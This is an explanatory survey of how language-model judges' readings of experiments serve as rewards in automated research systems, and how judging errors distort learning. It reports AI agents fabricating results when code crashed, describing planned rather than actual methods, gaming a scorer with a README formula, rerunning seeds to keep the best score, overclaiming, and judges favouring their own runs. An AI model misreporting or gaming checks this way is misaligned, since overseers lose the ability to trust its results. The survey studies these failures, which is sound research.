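# Language-model diagnosis as a reward in automated research, and how wrong evaluations corrupt learning

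## How a model's reading of an experiment becomes a reward

Automated research systems use language models to come up with an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the results. Much of this work concerns machine learning itself, where an experiment is a program and its result is a file of numbers, though *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) also lists chemistry among the fields where such agents are used. Some of these systems learn from their own results, which requires a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. In some of them, part or all of that signal comes from a language model that reads the results and writes down what they show, so if the model misreads an experiment, the system learns from the error.

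### One turn of the loop

Suppose a system is searching for a better attention layer, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on the words before it. This example is hypothetical, but real systems go through much the same steps. A language model proposes a change, such as an extra gate that controls how much distant text gets through, and writes the code for it. The system trains a small network with the new layer and saves a training log, a file of benchmark scores, and perhaps a plot of the loss, which is the network's average prediction error and should go down. A language model then reads these files and writes a paragraph reporting that the loss ended 1% below that of the unmodified network, that reading comprehension did not change, that the gate probably helps with long texts, and that the method is an improvement. The system computes a score from the paragraph, the files,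 or both, and the score changes what it tries next.

The paragraph is the diagnosis, a written account of what an experiment showed and why. Its last clause, which states whether the method worked, is the verdict, and the model that gives it is the judge. The next proposal may well build on the remark about long texts, even though that remark is not part of the verdict.

A system can change what it tries next in two rather different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model that makes the proposals is the policy, in effect a probability distribution over possible methods. After each batch of experiments the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that proposals with above-average reward become more likely and the others less so. In symbols, training pushes up

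$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}[R(m)],$$

where $m$ is a method, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $R(m)$ is the reward. Whether $m$ is any good enters this expression only through $R$.

Evolutionary search does not change the language model's weights. The system keeps a pool of earlier candidates, each with a number called its fitness. It picks some of the fittest as parents, asks the model to modify them, and adds the offspring to the pool. The search procedure still counts as a policy, and fitness as a reward, because fitness determines which methods get developed further.

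### Quality, measured reward and diagnostic reward

What everyone wants from such a loop is method quality: how much a method really improves on the baseline, as repeated and valid experiments would show. One can write it as

$$Q(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{performance}(m)-\text{performance}(\text{baseline})\right],$$

with the average running over random starting points, orderings of the data and whatever else varies between honest repetitions. Nobody observes $Q$ directly. A careful laboratory approximates it with many runs, and a research loop that gets through a thousand ideas usually can't afford many runs of each.

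The loop uses a proxy as its reward. A measured reward is one that fixed code computes from the result of running an experiment, such as the loss on held-out data. A diagnostic reward is one that the system computes wholly or partly from a diagnosis.

The measured reward, like the diagnostic reward, can differ from $Q$. A program can score well because of a lucky run, or by exploiting errors in how the reward is measured, which is known as reward hacking. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can improve on published AI research, warns that agents may find shortcuts that inflate their scores without reflecting real research ability, and it includes an inspection agent that looks for common forms of cheating. The two kinds of reward fail differently, because the wording of a method's description can't change the number that fixed code returns but may change the score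 from a judge that reads it.

### Why use a diagnosis at all

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for using a language model instead of fixed code, even though fixed code is harder to manipulate. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems that evolve programs with language models, work on problems where a program can check the answer, such as whether a construction is valid or how fast an algorithm runs. Many goals have no such check. Nobody has a formula for whether a chart is clear or an explanation is sound, but people can describe what they want in words, and a language model can compare a result with the description.

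Another motive is the cost of running experiments. In most pipelines for training research agents, the reward comes from running the agent's solution, and *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* treats this step as the bottleneck of the whole process. Machine learning has long replaced expensive ground truth with learned signals, such as the reward models that stand in for human raters in chatbot training, and the errors this causes are just as old. A diagnosis can't save the cost of the original run, because the judge needs its results, but a good one can save the cost of repeating the experiment or running a larger version. Cheng, Clark and Richardson describe one system where this could help, Genesys, in *Language Modeling by Language Models*. Its agents propose designs for language models, subject them to adversarial review, implement them, and then test only selected ones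 at larger and larger scales. At each selection, a model's judgment can replace a more expensive experiment.

The strongest reason to use a language model's diagnosis seems to be that a number carries very little information about causes. A loss of 4.41 against a baseline of 4.57 could be due to the new gate, the extra parameters that came with it, or a learning rate that happened to suit it. Whoever designs the next experiment needs a guess about the cause, and a language model can supply one.

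These motives lead systems to use a diagnosis at different points in the loop. As a score, it becomes all or part of a number that enters the reward. As a selection rule, it determines which candidate the system develops. For example, a judge reads five results and picks one, which amounts to a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. As advice, it goes into the text that the policy reads before its next attempt.

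Scores and selection rules are rewards in the strict sense because they assign a value to something the policy has already done. Advice assigns no value, but it still steers learning because the policy bases its proposals partly on what it has just read. A paragraph that credits the gate, for example, will lead the policy to propose more gates. A system whose reward is entirely measured can therefore still depend on a model's reading of its experiments. Actual systems tend to mix scores, selection rules and advice. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 both put model assessments inside the loop, and the two systems below mix these uses to different degrees.

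### ASI-Arch: a judge with a third of the fitness

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, describe ASI-Arch, an evolutionary system from July 2025 that searches for new forms of linear attention. These are attention layers whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The search starts from a known design called DeltaNet. One module, the Researcher, proposes a modified layer and writes its code; the Engineer trains and tests it, sending error logs back for repair when the run crashes; the Analyst writes up the results. Every candidate then gets a fitness:

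$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+\text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the candidate's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark score. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5, so a candidate that ties with DeltaNet gets 0.5. The system considers only differences within 10% of the baseline. It discards a candidate whose loss is more than 10% better, on the assumption that the network has access to the words it should predict. The judge marks each design from 1 to 10, and the system rescales a mark $s$ to $(s-1)/9$, which also runs from 0 to 1.

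This judge is given the performance figures, but its instructions go beyond diagnosis to cover the novelty of the idea and the complexity and computational efficiency of the architecture. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues also list correct implementation and convergence. The measured results therefore enter the fitness twice, through the sigmoids and through the judge's assessment of them. The fitness also includes the judge's opinions about design that no experiment has tested.

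This can affect a ranking. For example, candidate A might have squashed scores of 0.60 for loss and 0.60 for benchmarks, and a score of 0.50 from the judge. Candidate B might tie with the baseline on both measurements but get a high score from the judge.

| | Loss term | Benchmark term | Judge | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.567 |
| Candidate B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.633 |

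B wins with no measured gain. A less lopsided judgment would have the same effect. A leads by a total of 0.20 on the two measured terms, so B wins whenever the judge favours it by more than 0.20, which is 1.8 points on the ten-point scale.

The order matters because ASI-Arch uses it to choose parents and examples. The system keeps the 50 fittest candidates, draws each new parent at random from the top 10, and shows the Researcher four more from places 11 to 50 as examples. If B were tenth and A eleventh, B could become a parent, but A could only serve as an example.

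The actual influence of a nominal one-third weight depends on how steep the sigmoid is. On the standard curve, a relative gain of 10% comes out as 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of a tie, so a judge whose scores span the full range from 0 to 1 would determine nearly all the differences in fitness. Liu and colleagues want the curve to amplify small improvements, so theirs is presumably much steeper. But a steep curve flattens out near the top. Once the leading candidates are all near the ceiling on loss, further progress on loss barely changes their fitness, and the judge's score, which doesn't level off before its maximum of 10, can determine their order.

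The anchors of the judge's scale are also odd. The instructions put DeltaNet at 5 points and a successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10, which rescale to 0.44 and 1.00. In the small networks that ASI-Arch uses for exploration, the two designs have final losses of 4.5749 and 4.5678, a difference of about 0.16%, and average benchmark scores of 36.23 and 36.60. More than half of the judge's range thus covers a difference that is barely measurable. The anchors can be defended on the grounds that they add knowledge the small experiments lack, since Gated DeltaNet's lead grows in larger networks (42.10 against 41.16 at 340 million parameters). The small experiments are also noisy. The exploration stage samples 500 questions per benchmark, so a network that gets a third of them right has a sampling error of about two percentage points on each benchmark. A judge that knew which designs scale well would be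 useful, but the paper does not establish that this one does.

Liu and colleagues justify the judge as a guard against reward hacking. They argue that a search guided only by loss and benchmark scores will learn to raise the scores without producing better architectures, and that a qualitative term guards against this. A LessWrong post, *asi arch does this hold up*, objects that a judge of architectural quality invites hacking through persuasive writing, and that the paper reports neither calibration curves nor agreement between raters. The objection seems right, though the post identifies a vulnerability without showing that it was exploited. Liu and colleagues add to the concern by slightly raising the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They do this to get fuller justifications, even though the passage describing it is about consistency.

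The final results are more reliable than the search that led to them, because measurements determined which designs counted as successes. Of 1,773 candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The researchers used those measurements, along with limits on size and complexity, to choose which candidates to test in larger networks. They trained about 400 at that scale and counted 106 as state of the art. Five went through a longer training run and averaged between 48.18 and 48.51 on a set of language tasks, compared with 47.84 for the best human design tested. The judge influenced which designs the search explored, but Liu and colleagues did not run an ablation that repeated the search without it, so whether it made the search better or worse is unknown.

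ASI-Arch also uses diagnosis as advice. Its Analyst receives the candidate's metrics and training logs, along with results from the baseline and the candidate's parent and siblings, and has to infer by comparing them which modification caused which effect. The Analyst's write-up is stored in the database, and the Researcher reads it before designing a descendant of that candidate. The Analyst is instructed to prefer descriptions such as "commonsense reasoning improved significantly" to bare benchmark scores. This makes the advice readable but omits the size of the effect, which a reader would need to tell an improvement from luck on such noisy benchmarks.

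Some evidence suggests that the advice matters. Liu and colleagues had a language model trace each design component to its likely origin. It attributed 44.8% of the components in the 106 best architectures to analysis of earlier experiments, compared with 37.7% in the rest. They take this as proof that breakthroughs need analysis, but the result is a correlation based on labels that a language model assigned. It is safer to conclude only that later designs use the Analyst's write-ups.

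### MADE: a judge instead of a fitness function

Zhao and colleagues' system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution, November 2025), runs an evolutionary loop in which a language model's judgment is the only source of fitness, with no measured component. They warn that a judge's verdicts shift with wording and chance, and that evolution could produce solutions that fit the judge's biases instead of better solutions. To address this, they don't ask the judge whether a solution is good.

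One agent first breaks the user's request into a list of requirements $r_1,\dots,r_k$, each of which a result either meets or fails. For a chart these might be "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A second agent, the creator, produces a population of candidate solutions. The system executes each one to get the finished product (for code that draws a chart, the image) and throws out those that fail to run. The judge then answers yes or no for every requirement, $v_i\in\{0,1\}$, and writes out what is wrong. Fitness is the share of requirements met:

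$$g(v)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i.$$

The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, the top half become parents, and the creator revises each parent using the judge's written criticism. The same diagnosis is therefore used to score candidates, select parents and guide revisions. The experiments ran three rounds of evolution with a population of four, and the judge (GPT-4o) was a stronger model than the creator (GPT-4.1 nano).

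Zhao and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks. DevAI, from Zhuge et al.'s *Agent-as-a-Judge*, has 55 realistic AI programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. The "before" figures for DevAI come from the best candidate in MADE's first generation, but those for the other three benchmarks come from a single attempt by a plain language model.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Before | After |
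|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | Build AI applications | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI, whole tasks solved | The same | 3.64% | 1.82% |
| BigGen | Reason, plan, use tools | 4.28 of 5 | 4.90 of 5 |
| InfoBench, hard set | Satisfy many constraints at once | 72% | 95% |
| MatPlotBench | Write code that draws a given chart | 46.2 of 100 | 59.9 of 100 |

The case for MADE is that its gains are large, appear in four different domains, and cost little. A DevAI task cost $0.28, compared with $3.92 for GPT-Pilot, the strongest rival system, which met 39.9% of the requirements. Zhao and colleagues think this settles whether evolution can run on a judge's opinion alone. The results do show that such a loop doesn't produce only noise, which was a real possibility beforehand, but they are weaker evidence that the solutions got better.

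In the DevAI rows, the share of requirements met rose by 13 points while the share of tasks solved fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. With 55 tasks, that is a drop from two solved tasks to one, which means nothing by itself (GPT-Pilot solved three). But three rounds of evolution did not increase the number of tasks solved. The fitness function gives no reason to expect an increase, since $g$ counts every requirement equally and a candidate can steadily raise its score by meeting the easy ones.

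On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the reported score comes from the judge agent. The same role selects which outputs the loop keeps, so selection raises that score and a near-perfect 4.90 is hard to interpret. This is somewhat less of a problem on MatPlotBench, where the score reflects similarity to a reference image. On BigGen, InfoBench and MatPlotBench, comparing the loop with a single attempt also favors the loop. Some of the gain would presumably appear if the plain model had as many attempts and almost any sensible rule were used to pick an answer.

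Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of the judge's score from that of its advice by rerunning MatPlotBench without the written criticism, so that the creator saw only the score. The result fell from 59.85 to 54.30. A single attempt had reached 46.20, so the advice, which is not itself a reward, accounted for about two fifths of the total gain, if we take the judge's scoring at face value.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the judge's stability by having it score the same charts repeatedly, with added image noise and rescaling in one test and at a high temperature in the other. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between repeated ratings on which 1 is perfect, was 0.933 and 0.895 for single ratings. This good consistency addresses the concern that the judge's scores shift, but not the concern that they are biased, because a judge that overrates every smooth-looking heatmap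 by ten points would also be consistent.

MADE's requirements work because anyone can check them in the finished product, for example by looking at the chart to see whether it has a title. A research question such as whether a method improves on the baseline also takes a yes or a no, but no single log or plot contains the answer. The answer depends on how much the result would vary in another run, whether the baseline got a fair trial, and whether the test data leaked into training. A judge can confirm that an experiment ran, saved its results and plotted them, and still have to infer the item that matters, which is whether the method improved on the baseline.

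## The mistakes models make when they judge experimental results

A judge can make mistakes at several points between the code that ran and the sentence that sums it up. In the earlier attention gate example, the judge might report that the loss is 4.41 against a baseline of 4.57, that the gate helps because it lets more distant text through, and that the method is an improvement. The table gives five hypothetical situations in which that diagnosis would mislead the reader.

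| Error | What really happened |
|---|---|
| A value that was never measured | The training run crashed, and the model made up the 4.41. |
| A real value with the wrong label | The 4.41 came from a simpler layer that the model wrote when the gate would not run. |
| A wrong verdict on correct values | The unmodified network lands anywhere between 4.4 and 4.7, depending on its random starting point. |
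| A correct verdict with the wrong cause | The method is better, but only because of the extra parameters that came with the gate. |
| A faithful reading of an invalid experiment | The baseline had a faulty learning rate and hardly trained. |

These errors need different checks. Reading the log will catch an invented loss, and reading the code will catch a wrong label. Finding out whether a correctly reported result was due to chance requires running the experiment again. Checking whether the model named the wrong cause requires a new experiment, such as one that keeps the extra parameters and removes the gate.

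Much of the evidence concerns agents that judged their own experiments. A research loop can instead use a separate model as the judge, which may do better or worse, so the error rates below do not reliably predict how often a particular judge will err.

### Values that nobody measured

The best-known case of invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025), which collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops to test how well agents handle each stage, from the idea to the finished paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted the experimental stage of ten selected tasks using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, it reported results from synthesized or placeholder data.

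The execution logs show that when the code crashed or a dependency was missing, the agent often made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some of these cases because the numbers made no sense. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. A language-model judge caught more, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its access to the code and logs, since the human reviewers mostly read the papers.

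That model is now well out of date. Fei, Liu and colleagues give newer figures, from August 2026, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran each of eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks, most of them built from recent scientific papers. A judge agent then examined the code, logs, data and reports from each run and labelled the failures using a list of 45 patterns. It found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The tasks and criteria differ from those of MLR-Bench, so the two studies don't establish a trend, but fabrication now seems to depend heavily on the model.

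The labels behind these counts also come from a model. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge agent's agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, though the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the list of patterns. Fei and colleagues also don't report agreement for individual patterns, so any single rate from their study is approximate.

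### Real values with the wrong label

A diagnosis can report a real number but misidentify what produced it. Fei and colleagues found method descriptions that did not match the code in 72.1% of their runs. They think the agents describe what they planned to do rather than what they did. Unlike fabrication, this kind of unsupported claim was about equally common in all eight systems, so a stronger model may not be enough to prevent it.

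Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe how such a mismatch arises. They tried to take four machine learning ideas from proposal to paper with little human help, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation and Claude Code for the experiments. One idea was to combine a learned model of an unpredictable environment with a tree search over possible futures. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search with actor-critic learning, a standard and much simpler approach, but the method kept its old name. The scores were accurate, but they measured the replacement rather than the proposed method. In this case, the model that evaluated the experiment reported that the name was a misnomer.

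The label on a result can also give the wrong setting. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found agents that reported a score on part of a test as the score on the whole test.

Some mislabelled results also earn a high measured reward. In one task from Fei and colleagues' study, an agent must learn from examples how to solve a family of differential equations, and fixed code scores its predictions on new inputs. The task's README mentioned that the exact solution of one equation was $\sin(\pi x)$. The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. The scoring code could not detect that the agent had learned nothing, but a judge could have done so by reading the few lines of the program. This is one of the better arguments for using a judge.

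### Noise read as improvement

Shi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, provide the most direct evidence on wrong verdicts. They ran no agents themselves but analysed the logs of 119 existing runs, which covered 12 tasks from three benchmarks:

- PostTrainBench (91 runs, six tasks) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model.
- Chip-Bench (20 runs, five tasks) asks it to optimise a hardware design, which a hidden grader scores.
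- The nanoGPT speedrun (8 runs, one task) asks it to beat the record for training a small language model quickly.

The logs are too long for people to read in bulk, so a language model did the first reading. It went through each log five steps at a time and copied out passages in which the agent stated a belief, made a prediction or carried out a test. A program discarded any passage that did not occur word for word in the log. For questions that need more than one passage, such as whether a test bears on a particular claim, the model answered three times and the majority answer counted. Ordinary code did the remaining assembly and counting.

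An experiment has a verdict if the agent read the result and stated what it showed. Many experiments have no verdict. Agents gave a verdict and never withdrew it for 37% of the 6,115 experiments on PostTrainBench, 24% of those on Chip-Bench and 85% of those on the speedrun.

Shi and colleagues tested the verdicts against separate records of what each experiment achieved, which they had for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 Chip-Bench experiments. They counted an improvement as real if the logged result beat the run's previous best. For each experiment, they also checked whether a later one modified or extended it.

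| The agent's verdict | Really improved: speedrun | Really improved: Chip-Bench | Built on later: speedrun | Built on later: Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed on the speedrun were real, and only 29% on Chip-Bench, but the two tasks led to different kinds of false claims.

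On the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were informative: an experiment that the agent called an improvement was about 16 times as likely to be one as an experiment it dismissed. But the agents claimed improvements far too often. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, because running the same configuration twice changes the loss by more than most changes to the configuration do. An agent that sees a lower loss and reports an improvement has read the loss correctly but has not accounted for how much it varies between identical runs.

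On Chip-Bench, the agent's verdicts were close to uninformative. Of the experiments it claimed as improvements, 29% were real improvements, compared with 31% of those on which it gave no verdict. The figure for dismissed experiments was 20%, but the difference may be due to chance. If the 150 experiments were split evenly among the three groups, each percentage would have a standard error of about six points. Shi and colleagues don't explain the poor results on Chip-Bench. A plausible reason is that the grader is hidden, so an agent has to guess from its own measurements how the grader will score a design.

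The agents also relied on their verdicts more on the speedrun than on Chip-Bench. On the speedrun, they built on 91% of the experiments they had called improvements and only 20% of those they had dismissed. As a result, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. On Chip-Bench, the verdict made little difference to what the agents did next, so a wrong one was less likely to do harm. The speedrun verdicts were more informative, but they could also misdirect more work because the agents acted on them.

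Those follow-ups take time that could go to new ideas, which seem to produce most of the progress. On the speedrun, first tries of ideas produced 72% of the total gain. On Chip-Bench, fourth and later tries made up 36% of the experiments but produced 10% of the gain. On 9 of the 10 tasks across the three benchmarks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did.

A few agents also exploited noise in their results. The GPT models in the study rarely broke the rules of PostTrainBench. In three of the four cases where they did, they reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score.

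The 16% and 29% come from only six speedrun runs and ten Chip-Bench runs. They also don't quite count false wins, which are experiments judged an improvement when the method is no better than the baseline. A method can beat the baseline and still fall short of the run's best result so far, and some agents may have meant only that it beat the baseline. A lucky early result makes this worse, because a method that is really better can then fail to beat it. On the other hand, if each logged result is a single noisy measurement, some of the improvements counted as real were also luck.

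Shi and colleagues used language models to extract the verdicts, Grok-4.6 for the speedrun logs and GLM-5.3 for the other two benchmarks, so part of the contrast between the tasks could come from using different models. The word-for-word rule guarantees that a passage exists, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. When the researchers scored the same logs again, their scores for the agents' research habits changed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 when a different model scored them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't directly test the verdict labels. They also checked records by hand. The extraction is probably more accurate than the verdicts, because it is easier to tell whether an agent called something an improvement than whether it was one.

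### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

Fei and colleagues found that the agent succeeded for the wrong reason in 43.8% of their runs. In 52.4%, it presented a side effect of its own pipeline as a scientific finding.

Models can also misdiagnose failures, as happened in one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts. The experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to study teamwork between agents. Claude Code kept installing an old Hanabi library that nobody maintains any more, so Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative. When the program later failed for an unrelated reason, the model correctly reported the failure but blamed the new library and switched back to the old one, undoing a correct repair.

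If a model misidentifies the cause of a result, the error doesn't immediately affect a reward that depends only on whether the method worked. The error does matter when the diagnosis also serves as advice, as in ASI-Arch. The cause is also the hardest part of a diagnosis to check, because the log of a single run usually fits several explanations equally well.

### Faithful readings of invalid experiments

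An experiment can have correct numbers and labels and still fail to answer its question. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study had to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the energy use of heating and cooling systems as accurately as a neural network. It used real data, split them properly by date, and correctly calculated that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network had an $R^2$ of 0.076, so it explained less than 8% of the variation in the data and was barely better than always predicting the average. Such networks typically reach more than 0.6, as the agent itself noted, so the comparison showed only that this one had failed to train.

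In its own review section, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. It did not retrain the network or add a trivial baseline, though either would have taken very little work.

The most common failure in the study was for the research agent to identify a critical problem in its own work and then report its conclusion unchanged. The judge agent found this in 82.5% of runs. The exact figure calls for some caution because the human experts found it harder to agree on the group of patterns that includes this one. If it is even roughly right, many diagnoses contain a correct criticism and a verdict that ignores it. A system that computes its reward from the verdict will then reward a claim that the same document has already undermined.

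Other evaluators have correctly identified broken experiments. In another of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, the agent had to build a baseline by reimplementing Dreamer, a system that learns to act by predicting the consequences of its actions. The rebuilt version mistakenly received dummy rewards of zero, so the part that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from. The evaluating model rejected the comparison as invalid because the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. In the tree-search project, the same evaluator flagged that the test environment was too easy to distinguish the new method from its baseline, since both had avoided every catastrophe.

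### Reading summaries instead of logs

Trehan and Chopra's evaluator could be perceptive, but their models often declared success despite obvious failures, picking out the positive indicators at the top of the results and ignoring basic problems underneath. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluator's reliance on report files instead of the raw logs. The coding agent wrote these files during each experiment to summarise its progress, so if it described a failed run as a success, the evaluator started from that description.

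Models made a similar mistake in the one project that was published, a study of whether inconsistent answers reveal attempts to get around a model's safety training. Some outputs were degenerate, and no model flagged them until a person stepped in. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from raw logs, statistics and original outputs. Their study can't show how much this would help, because it covers four ideas and they did not run the same evaluation with and without the logs. Fei and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They gave one judge only the transcript of a run, in a single call. They gave another the code, logs, data and report, and let it run code. The first judge found 63.5% of the failures that humans had labeled, and the second found 80.7%. The second judge also had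 a detailed rubric and had to cite evidence for each problem, so access to the files may not account for the whole difference.

### How far the verdict depends on the judge

Judges who can open the same files can still disagree about whether a claim goes too far. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 178 requests that people had sent to a commercial science agent and ran each one with nine models. Three language models independently judged all 1,602 runs. They could open the files from each run but were not told which model had produced it.

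The most frequent complaint was overclaiming. How common it was depends on how many judges have to agree:

| Judges who tagged the run as overclaiming | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

So about half of the runs with the tag got it from only one judge. The average judge tagged 31.4% of runs. If the judges had agreed perfectly, all three rows would show that figure. If each had tagged runs at random at that rate, about 68% of runs would have at least one tag and 3% would have three. The judges were clearly responding to something in the runs, but systems that relied on different judges would get different answers.

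Brueckner and colleagues can't tell which judge was right, because no human scored the runs. Many of the requests involved no experiment, so the rates don't apply directly to experimental verdicts. The disagreement probably carries over, though, because the judges differed most on scientific accuracy, which matters most for an experiment. Their accuracy scores were 1.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.59 for communication.

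The judges agreed much more on how the runs ranked than on how good they were. The average rank correlation between two judges was 0.83, but the strictest judge considered 22.2% of runs fully successful and the most lenient 48.9%. Selecting runs by their rank is therefore safer than relying on a yes-or-no verdict, which needs a threshold. The judges' confidence ratings would not have identified the disputed cases. The judges disagreed about whether a run was fully successful in 35% of cases, but rated their own confidence below 0.7 in only 1.5% of assessments.

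Some of the disagreement looks like favouritism. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the nine models being judged. After correcting for its general strictness, Brueckner and colleagues found that it scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other two judges did. It gave Claude Opus 5, its closest competitor, an average of 6.40, while the others gave that model 8.15 and 8.29. Grok 4.5, which also judged its own runs, showed almost no such effect. MLR-Bench may contain an earlier example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave much higher scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro did to experiments that Claude Code had run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

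### Which way the errors lean

Most of these mistakes make results look better than they are. Trehan and Chopra believe this optimism probably comes from training on human preferences, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful and may teach them to describe weak evidence too favourably. This is a conjecture, since they did not compare models before and after such training, and other explanations fit the same behaviour. For example, when real improvements are rare, noise alone can produce a large surplus of false wins, even if the judge is unbiased and accepts every measurement as accurate.

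In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents came up with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Their final papers presented negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too small to support them. The original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

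In dozens of rounds of revision, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, but another run with a different model and different agent software showed nearly all the same failures.

An experiment too small to detect an improvement can't show that there is none, so a confident negative verdict on it is also an error. Judging by Shi and colleagues' figures, this error is much more common on some tasks than on others. On the speedrun, only one in 100 of the experiments that agents dismissed had improved on the run's best result, compared with one in five on Chip-Bench.

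## How wrong verdicts change what is learned

A learning system moves toward whatever earns more reward on average over many verdicts, so a judge that errs often can still guide it well if it errs equally often on every kind of method. If the judge wrongly declares some kinds of method winners more often than others, it can guide the system toward worse methods even when it is fairly accurate overall.

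### What a method earns on average

The simplest diagnostic reward is 1 when the judge labels an experiment an improvement and 0 otherwise. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real improvements that it labels as improvements. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of methods no better than the baseline that it labels as improvements.

Now take a kind of method that the policy can try in many versions, such as a gate in an attention layer, and let $q$ be the probability that a version really improves on the baseline. A version earns the reward either by being good and recognised or by being no good and slipping through:

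$$\mathbb{E}[R]=q\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-q)\cdot\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+q\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

The difference $D=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is the judge's discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index. If the error rates are the same for every kind of method, a kind that works a fraction $p$ of the time earns an average reward of $\text{FPR}+Dp$, so only the $Dp$ term differs between kinds. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, a kind that works 10% of the time earns 0.35 on average and one that works 40% of the time earns 0.50. The better kind still earns more, but a gap of 0.30 in success rate becomes a gap of 0.15 in average reward.

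When discrimination is zero, $q$ drops out of the formula and the reward carries no information about quality. When it is negative, worse methods get higher rewards. Accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination. For example, if one method in ten is a real improvement, a judge that rejects every method is right 90% of the time but has zero discrimination.

### What random errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors play out over a whole training run. They studied GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the algorithm compares each with the rest of its group. The comparison produces a number called the advantage,

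$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, then in the simplest case, with very small training steps, it changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

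Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $D$ is positive, so the sign of $D$ determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. Noise changes how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues estimate that a discrimination of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. The rate of change is also zero at $p=1$, so a policy that never finds a real improvement can't learn from even a perfect judge.

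This result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and that there is no KL penalty, a term that many training setups add to keep the model close to its starting point. With the penalty, training settles at a compromise that depends on $D$, so noise lowers final performance as well as delaying it.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table gives the figures after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

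| Discrimination | FPR | TPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 16.0% |
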